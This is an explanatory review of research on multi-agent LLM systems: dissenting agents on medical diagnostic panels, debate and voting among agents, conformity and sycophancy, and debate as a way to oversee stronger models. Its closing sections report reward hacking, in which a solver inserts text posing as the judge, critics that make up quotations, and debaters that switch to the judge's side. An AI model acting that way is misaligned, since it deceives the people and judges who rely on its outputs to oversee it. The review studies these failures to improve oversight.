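The improvement is smaller than it looks because the first junior doctor gave one diagnosis before the discussion but two after it, and either of the two could count as correct. In one case, the right answer (thiamine deficiency) was the first choice in three of the five discussions and the second choice in the other two. Ke and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4 Turbo alone without the instruction to be hasty. All three groups had a devil's advocate, so the results can't show how much that role contributed.

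The choice of cases also favours dissent. Let a be the share of first diagnoses that are right, c the share of wrong ones that dissent corrects, and d the share of right ones that it overturns. Dissent then changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × d.

In this experiment a was zero, so the devil's advocate had no correct diagnoses to overturn. If dissent corrected half of the wrong diagnoses and overturned a tenth of the right ones, accuracy would rise by 26 percentage points when 40 per cent of first diagnoses were right, but fall by 4 points when 90 per cent were right. A dissenter that helps with puzzling cases may therefore lower accuracy in routine ones.

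This may be one reason MAI-DxO improved the accuracy of weaker models more than that of o3, although its other roles probably helped them too. SDBench contains no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often the panel's discussion would lead it to diagnose a healthy patient with an illness.

### Adding and removing the dissenter

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, compared panels with and without a dissenter. They were concerned about "silent agreement", in which agents settle on an answer without discussing it. In MedAgents and MDAgents, two earlier systems in which LLM agents play medical specialists, this happened on 61 to 89 per cent of hard questions from two medical question sets. Some of this may be conformity, but agents that started with the same answer would also have nothing to discuss.

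Wang and colleagues blame silent agreement for most of the two systems' errors and report a statistically significant link with accuracy, but their percentages suggest that the link is weak. For MedAgents on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, silent agreement produced 64.0 per cent of all answers and 61.9 per cent of wrong answers. In the other three comparisons, its share was higher among wrong answers than among all answers, but by no more than about 7 percentage points.

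Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, named after a story in which a catfish keeps a tank of sardines moving. A moderator agent first rates the question's difficulty. If it is medium, the moderator recruits several specialists and a Catfish Agent. The specialists give their initial diagnoses, then take turns commenting on one another's reasoning. The Catfish Agent challenges the group when it finds weak arguments or overlooked alternatives. Its challenges range from gentle questions to blunt objections, depending on how quickly and uncritically the others are agreeing. The discussion ends when two challenges in a row change nothing, or after a set number of rounds. The moderator then decides, and a Catfish Agent can criticize the moderator too.

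Wang and colleagues tested this design with parts removed in turn, using GPT-4o on hard MedQA questions. The rate of silent agreement was measured only on medium-difficulty questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 62% |
| Criticises the moderator only | 39% | 52% |
| Criticises the specialists only | 44% | 33% |
| Criticises both, neutral tone | 45% | 23% |
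| Criticises both, adjusted tone | 50% | 17% |

This is better evidence that dissent helps than either MAI-DxO or Ke and colleagues provide, because the rest of the panel stayed the same. The agent dissented in both of the last two rows, so the 5-point gain between them came from adjusting its tone.

Some of the differences may still be due to chance. The number of questions the moderator rated as medium ranged from 30 to 43 across versions, so the panels didn't handle the same questions in the same way. A Catfish Agent also adds computation, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with an extra agent that reviewed the case without having to disagree.

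### Panels compared with a single model

A panel with a dissenter can beat the same panel without one and still do no better than a single model. On the hard MedQA questions, GPT-4o scored 32 per cent when it answered directly and 39 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The GPT-4o panel scored 36 per cent without its dissenter, the Catfish Agent, which was below the step-by-step result. The full panel scored 50 per cent, but o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, scored 53 per cent by itself. Running the full panel on o3-mini raised the score to 62 per cent.

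Results on other question sets were mixed. On the medical questions in the MMLU-Pro set, the Catfish panel scored 50 per cent, GPT-4o answering directly scored 21 per cent, and MedAgents and MDAgents scored 8 per cent each. On two other sets, GPT-4o did slightly better than the Catfish panel without any communication between agents, by working through each question several times and taking the most common answer. It scored 35 per cent against the panel's 34 on one set, and 30.1 against 28.8 on the other.

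*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports that MedAgents and MDAgents, both running on DeepSeek-V3, did not meaningfully improve on that model alone when tested on hospital records. *ConfAgents* (2025) found that a consultation among several agents could take nearly 50 times as long as a single answer, often for a marginal gain in accuracy. However, *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) presents a multi-agent method that consistently beat single-agent prompting on three sets of diagnostic cases.

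Extra computation could explain some of these gains. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of LLM panels that give second opinions, argues that earlier studies of medical panels don't show that interaction itself causes the improvement. It calls for comparisons with a single model that uses the same amount of computation. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agents gain from arguing or from having more chances to find the answer. The extra computation hardly matters to a hospital, since Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case.

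Clinical evaluations haven't settled the matter either. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study based on real emergency records from Beth Israel, a Boston hospital. Using only what the records contained at the time, a single AI model diagnosed patients more accurately overall than two experienced physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, Microsoft plans to have patients at the same hospital interact with MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with physicians', but has given no start date. Microsoft's study would also need to test the underlying model alone to show whether the panel itself helps.

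### Assigned and sincere dissent

An assigned dissenter objects because its instructions require it to, so its objection doesn't carry the same information as one from an agent that has reached a different conclusion, even if the wording is identical.

Suppose the leading diagnosis has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and a sincere dissenter objects to 60 per cent of wrong diagnoses and 20 per cent of right ones. Out of 100 cases, it objects to 18 of the 30 wrong diagnoses and 14 of the 70 right ones. When it objects, the chance that the diagnosis is right falls to 14 in 32, or about 44 per cent. An assigned dissenter that objects every time leaves the chance at 70 per cent, because the mere fact that it objects is uninformative, like a message in a babbling equilibrium.

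An assigned dissenter's objection can still be useful if the other agents can check it. In the invented case, anyone on the panel could look at the potassium result and see that it didn't fit. A vague warning about anchoring would have given them nothing to check. The Catfish Agent can decide not to intervene, and if it does so more often when the reasoning is sound, its silence is some evidence of sound reasoning.

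Assigning the role also doesn't give an agent any new knowledge. All five doctors in MAI-DxO are the same model, so Dr. Challenger is likely to share the others' blind spots. *AI Consilium* similarly warns that a specialist role label in a prompt is not the same as tested medical expertise.

Panels can get sincere dissent without telling any model to disagree, by combining models that make different mistakes. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) compared single models, single-vendor teams and mixed-vendor teams. The mixed-vendor teams consistently did best, especially on hard cases, because one model often found a diagnosis that another had missed. These studies did not test whether adding an appointed dissenter would help such a team.

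## Agents discussing a question until they agree

In a consensus-seeking debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They all aim to get the answer right, and none is assigned to dissent, so they disagree only when they have reached different conclusions. Most studies use exam-style questions with known answers, so researchers can easily check whether the discussion helped.

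### The procedure and its early results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version that many later studies copied:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and uses them to update its own.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a set number of rounds.
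4. If they still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

In one example, two agents had to work out how many gems were in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent guessed at the number of rubies and answered 225. The second worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected the rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, it accepted the correct answer, 595.

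Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. Where possible, they also tried a majority vote without discussion.

| Task | One agent | Vote only | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths problems | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not tested | 73.8% |

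On the school maths problems, discussion beat voting by 4 points, but each score had a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The gain in arithmetic is less likely to be due to chance.

Discussion also sometimes produced a right answer that no agent had started with, which a vote among the initial answers could not have done. In one problem, a computer restarts 40 per cent of the way through a download, which then has to begin again. ChatGPT first gave a total time of 120 minutes, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave 100. After receiving Bard's answer, ChatGPT gave the correct total, 160.

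### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents answer it independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6 per cent
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9 per cent
- All five are right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8 per cent

If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote without any discussion is right about 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such agents, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if the agents are always right or wrong together, because the majority is then right only 60 per cent of the time. The agents also have to be right more often than not. If each of the five were right 40 per cent of the time, the majority would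 be right only 32 per cent of the time.

Comparing one agent with a group that talks and then votes therefore mixes the effect of talking with the effect of voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by also having groups of five agents vote on their first answers, before any discussion. The table shows average accuracy across seven sets of questions for two small models.

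| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |

All of the gain here comes from voting, and discussion reduces it. For Qwen, the difference comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and two rounds of discussion scored 76 per cent. On the other six sets, the two methods averaged about the same. Groups of three GPT-4 agents also did about equally well with and without a round of discussion.

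Choi and colleagues found that discussion had done better in earlier studies partly because those studies used simple rules to extract the final answer from an agent's text, and the rules sometimes missed a correct one. With those rules, Qwen scored 67.0 per cent on school maths by voting and 75.3 per cent after discussion. When the agents had to state their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0 per cent and discussion 88.7 per cent. Some of the early gains from discussion may therefore have come from agents writing answers that the rules could extract.

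### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They model an agent's belief in the right answer as a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays the same.

We can picture an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer the group gave, including its own.

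Say each of five agents starts with ten balls, six of them for the right answer. On average, three of the five answers will be right, which brings the urn to nine right balls out of 15, still 60 per cent. If all five answers happen to be right, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. If only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent. More generally, if an urn holds n balls, a share p of them is right, and the agent hears k answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is

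(n × p + k × p) / (n + k) = p.

Voting after the discussion doesn't help either. In this example, the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the discussion and about 67.5 per cent after it. The agents have all heard the same answers, so they are now more likely to be right or wrong together.

The measurements fit the model fairly well. On most question sets, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from one round to the next, although Qwen's fell from 49 to 40 per cent over five rounds on formal logic. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81 per cent, but the agents' average was already down to 54 per cent in the first recorded round. The first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy, which the model doesn't predict.

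Discussion can help only if at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong in a way that favours right answers. One assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a right answer comes with a calculation that others can check, more agents should adopt it than would adopt a wrong one. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme case by making agents keep any right answer they produced. This raised accuracy on formal logic from 50 to 68 per cent after five rounds, but it required the answer key. A practical substitute, in which agents kept answers that matched the majority, raised Qwen's average accuracy to about 76 per cent, still slightly below voting alone.

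The model also assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, no better informed than the agent itself. Discussion could help if some agents knew more and the others gave their answers extra weight. Mixing different agents isn't enough, because if they all hold their beliefs equally firmly and each hears all the others, the group's average belief stays the same in expectation.

Finally, the agents in the model don't learn new facts from each other. Agents that start with different information have much more to gain from talking.

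### Giving up right answers

The assumptions can also fail in a way that makes the group less accurate, if agents give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in all ten possible groups of three. They compared each group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds.

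Discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on commonsense questions, by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. It also lowered the accuracy of seven groups on the MMLU exam questions. Accuracy in the worst-affected group, made up of one Llama and two Mistral agents, fell from 40 to 28 per cent. But discussion improved the accuracy of six groups on school maths, perhaps because agents can check one another's calculations.

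Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Where accuracy fell, they corrected too few wrong answers to make up for the right ones they abandoned. This doesn't by itself prove that wrong answers are more persuasive, since a group that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. The harmful changes did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. Presumably the agents had already been trying to answer correctly.

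Giving in to a majority is often sensible. If each of the five agents is right 60 per cent of the time, and four independently give one answer while the fifth gives the other, the four are right about 77 per cent of the time, so the fifth should switch. But if three of the four simply copied the first, there are only two independent opinions, and the majority's chance of being right drops to 50 per cent. Discussion makes these two cases hard to tell apart, because no agent's answer is independent after the first round.

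Laboratory tests of conformity use scripted peers that are always wrong, so they measure the harm of following a majority but not the benefit. They are modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports results for 23 open-weight models faced with a unanimous wrong group. The models abandoned their own right answers on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0 per cent of questions where they had to recall a fact without any options.

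In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models. When seven peers gave a wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time, or 6.7 per cent when they reasoned step by step first. People did so 32 per cent of the time in a comparable 1990 experiment.

Conformity also depended on the peers' identity. When models answered without step-by-step reasoning, conformity rose to 16.7 per cent if the wrong peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent if they belonged to another. Even an arbitrary division into blue and green groups affected conformity.

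In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer lowered people's rate of conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, an ally from the majority's group had no effect on the models' conformity. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. In a team that labels its agents by vendor or role, a correct minority may therefore have little influence, or even make other agents more likely to conform to the wrong answer.

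*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested also conformed to its peers, mainly when their answers were close to its own. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. A few agents that suggest a series of small, plausible changes might therefore shift a model's answer further than many agents that push for one large change.

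*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates cases in which an agent conforms to a better majority from cases in which it conforms to a worse one. In groups of LLM agents, a single case of either kind could determine whether the group gained or lost from its discussion.

### Majorities without a right answer

Agents follow majorities even when there is no right answer. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* in which agents chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Nobody told them to agree, but most of the models tended to pick the more popular option. GPT-4o agents could reach a consensus in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. This could be useful when agents only need to make the same choice, like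 drivers agreeing on which side to pull over to.

It is more worrying when the agents have a preference and the majority overrides it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One agent at a time saw what the others supported and then chose a side. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the formula

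½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]).

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 when nobody holds it to 1 when everybody does. The number β measures how strongly the model follows majorities, h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With the invented values β = 2 and h = 0.2, a model picks the first opinion 69 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of the group holds the second. The group can therefore stay with the second opinion even though its members lean towards the first.

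In simulations with 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the initial split of opinion affected the outcome on some topics but not on others. The agents always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, however few of them supported it at first. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, an evenly divided group always settled on self-identification, but a group that started with 90 per cent favouring biological sex almost always kept that view.

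De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 stubborn agents to the 50, programmed to support biological sex classification, and later removed them. By then the group had changed sides, and it did not change back. Gemma agents could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for ChatGPT. The agents saw one another's choices but no arguments, so real discussions may go differently.

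### When each agent holds part of the evidence

All the agents in a typical debate experiment see the same question. Anthropic instead tested agents that had different information, using a "hidden profile" task from research on human groups. In this type of task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are spread among the members.

For example, four agents might have to choose between two flats. They all know the same two advantages of flat A, while flat B has four advantages and each agent knows a different one. Each agent knows two advantages of A and one of B, so without discussion they would all vote for A. Adding more agents with the same gaps in their knowledge wouldn't change the result. If the agents pool what they know through discussion, B wins by four advantages to two.

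In Anthropic's experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties to buy, and then voted. Each model played 400 times. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had it. The groups that chose wrongly failed either to share the facts or to give them enough weight.

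Four agents voting at random between two options would produce a correct majority in 5 out of 16 cases, or 31 per cent. This is lower than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss because a 2–2 tie doesn't give the right option a majority. A model that scores 17 per cent is still doing worse than chance, which makes sense if the agents mostly follow the misleading facts they share.

The agents had no reason to hide anything from one another, and in the theory of cheap talk, honest messages work well in that situation. But an agent has to recognise that its own fact is important, mention it, and keep raising it after the others have started to agree. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same ways.

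In a companion test, a single agent chose between routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from the contradictions. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Giving more weight to one member's lone claim helps a group with a hidden profile but can hurt a group with a liar in it.

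### Telling agents to agree or disagree

Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can solve both problems. Since the first debate experiments, researchers have nevertheless tried to adjust how readily agents agree. Du and colleagues compared two prompts. One told agents to update their answers "based off" the others' opinions, and the other told them to treat those opinions as "additional advice". With the second prompt, agents kept their own answers longer and ended up with better ones. Du and colleagues described the models as fairly "agreeable", perhaps because developers had trained them on human feedback.

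Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues built a system in which agents disagree by design, arguing "tit for tat" until a judge settles the answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, found no generally accepted definition of debate that covers both this system and Du's. In 2024, Smit and colleagues had identified six features that vary between debate systems, such as the number of rounds and whether there is a judge. Comparing whole systems therefore can't show how much disagreement itself contributes.

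Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied how agreeable the agents were and kept the procedure the same. They were studying sycophancy, or agreeing too readily, which earlier research had mostly examined between a model and its user. They used eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" told to think independently and be willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" told to put harmony first, even above accuracy.

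The mix of peacemakers and troublemakers had only a small effect on accuracy. In pairs of Qwen3-32B agents answering commonsense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0 to 83.9 per cent, and two peacemakers did worst. In pairs that combined Qwen with Llama 3.3-70B, it ranged from 79.0 to 82.1 per cent, and two troublemakers did best. The largest difference in any setting was 5.9 points. Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, but the evidence against two peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

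They also report that the agents most prone to dropping right answers were the most sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.90. That figure needs some caution because the two measures overlap. Another model rated sycophancy by looking for agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning independently.

Prompts can have a larger effect when they explicitly tell agents to conform. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested groups of 10 to 40 GPT-4o-mini agents. Most of the agents privately opposed a policy but were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in", and between 55 and 65 per cent of them conformed. This result is better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of its own tendency to give in.

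Asking agents to resist their peers also has a drawback. *Conformity Mitigations* measured how often models kept a right answer when their peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a right answer from peers after making a mistake. Instructions that made models better at keeping right answers made them worse at accepting corrections. A model told to favour its own answer does so whether its peers are right or wrong. As with appointed dissenters on diagnostic panels, such instructions help only if the others are wrong often enough.

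Step-by-step reasoning might be better at helping a model resist wrong answers without also resisting correct ones, since it gives the model a way to check an answer instead of a reason to distrust its peers. It halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but the majority there was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning would also make the models slower to accept a correction.

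## Debaters arguing opposite sides before a judge

In a competitive debate, two agents defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Each agent gains by exposing errors in the other's answer, whereas agents that discuss a question together have little reason to look for flaws in an answer they have all accepted. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of debate as a way for people or weaker models to supervise more knowledgeable models.

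### The debate game

Developers train models partly on human ratings, which only works if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for tasks where they can't. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing it against each other. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

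In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of what could be said about beaches or weather, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case.

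Debate can let a judge settle questions too large to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The correct number is 78,498, but the judge doesn't have time to count them. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits a single number is left, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could decide any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

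The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested it with a program as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, each claimed it was a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, so about half of the gain came from that requirement.

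The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential. Two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

### Evidence the judge can check

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a similar problem in 1986. In their model, interested parties can hold back evidence but can't fabricate it. A judge who hears from only one party has to work out what else that party could have shown and assume that anything it withheld hurts its case. If two informed parties want opposite decisions, even a naive judge can learn the truth, because any fact that one of them would rather hide helps the other.

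For example, a judge might have to decide whether the captain in a story knew that the ship was damaged. The judge can't read the story, but software can check whether a quotation appears in it. One debater quotes the sentence "The captain had read the engineer's report." The quotation is genuine but misleading, so the other debater has an incentive to quote the next sentence, "It described the previous voyage." Without the software, either debater could have made up its quotation, and the judge would have only cheap talk from both sides.

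Besides opposed interests and checkable evidence, debaters need enough time to present the evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debaters who take turns revealing facts, any one of which the judge can verify. A debater gains nothing by lying, since the opponent can tell the judge which fact to check. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of those facts. A shorter debate may not help the judge at all. For example, if the question is whether an even number of ten switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, a judge who has seen nine of them still has only a 50 per cent chance of being right.

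### Early tests with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a hard comprehension question. The debate lasted three rounds, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story. The judge, either a model or a person, couldn't see the story. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, which the researchers assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

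| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate made up for much of the judge's disadvantage in not seeing the story, though a model judge that read the story scored 92.5 per cent. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it when the judge heard from only one adviser. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

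The judges in this experiment lacked information, but a supervisor of advanced models might instead lack skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both cases in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the others, which included mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of question. The table compares judges' results with debate to their results with no help. It leaves out one set of questions about images, where debate made no significant difference.

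| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate was therefore mainly useful for passing on information. Even then, judges did best when they could simply read the article.

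The single adviser in both studies is a weak baseline for debate because it defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 per cent. Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that defended their own answer. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was correct 84 per cent of the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 84 per cent but accept all its mistakes. In the equivalent debates, judges caught many more of those mistakes but also rejected more of the right answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile in training, where a judge that accepts a mistake rewards the model for it.

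### When newer models benefit

Results with recent models are still mixed, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. The researchers compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed, and scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

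The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

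The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of it, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If this holds more widely, a supervisor could get most of the benefit of a debate from one good critique.

Debates between newer models have also helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It did not change significantly among those with a single adviser (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

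A score of 57.6 per cent is only a little better than chance, and far below the 88 per cent that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and participants were different. But the judges in the newer study read at most 600 words of argument with no verified quotations, so we would expect a weaker result if debate helps by giving judges evidence they can check.

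### Arguing for what a model believes

An agent that defends a wrong answer may be lying, or it may believe the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate these cases with 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then argued both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

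All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This fits the assumption that lying is harder, but the debaters may also have won with their own beliefs partly because the judge already shared them. About 85 per cent of the time, the judge picked the same side of a question regardless of which model defended it, and models trained on similar text may well hold similar opinions. The questions also have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show that truth has an advantage.

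When GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose a side and knew the judge was likely to disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side. A debater trained only to win might learn to do the same.

When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant effect of speaking order in 2024. Having both debaters write at the same time avoids the problem.

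### Training debaters to win

Almost all of these experiments only told models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them on the results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 model this way on mathematics problems. As a baseline, they trained a solver on the verdicts of a weaker judge. The solver learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. By 60 per cent through training, nearly every solution contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

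In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a solver trained with an answer key. The gain over the baseline is small, but with debate the accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is useful for tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

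The reward for winning also overrode the critics' instructions. Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both groups attacked solutions and picked at the wording of the problems.

### Rhetoric

Critics can win without being right. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

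They also ran debates in which the judge couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them instead of checking them against the solution, which it had been given. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may help more in training, or with very weak judges, than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

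Human judges have weaknesses too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge debaters that were better than them at persuasion and deception. Models have since become very persuasive. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched a team of four agents (a researcher, a strategist, a writer and a reviewer) against ten experienced debaters in Chinese competitive debates, and found the agents and humans about equally good. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

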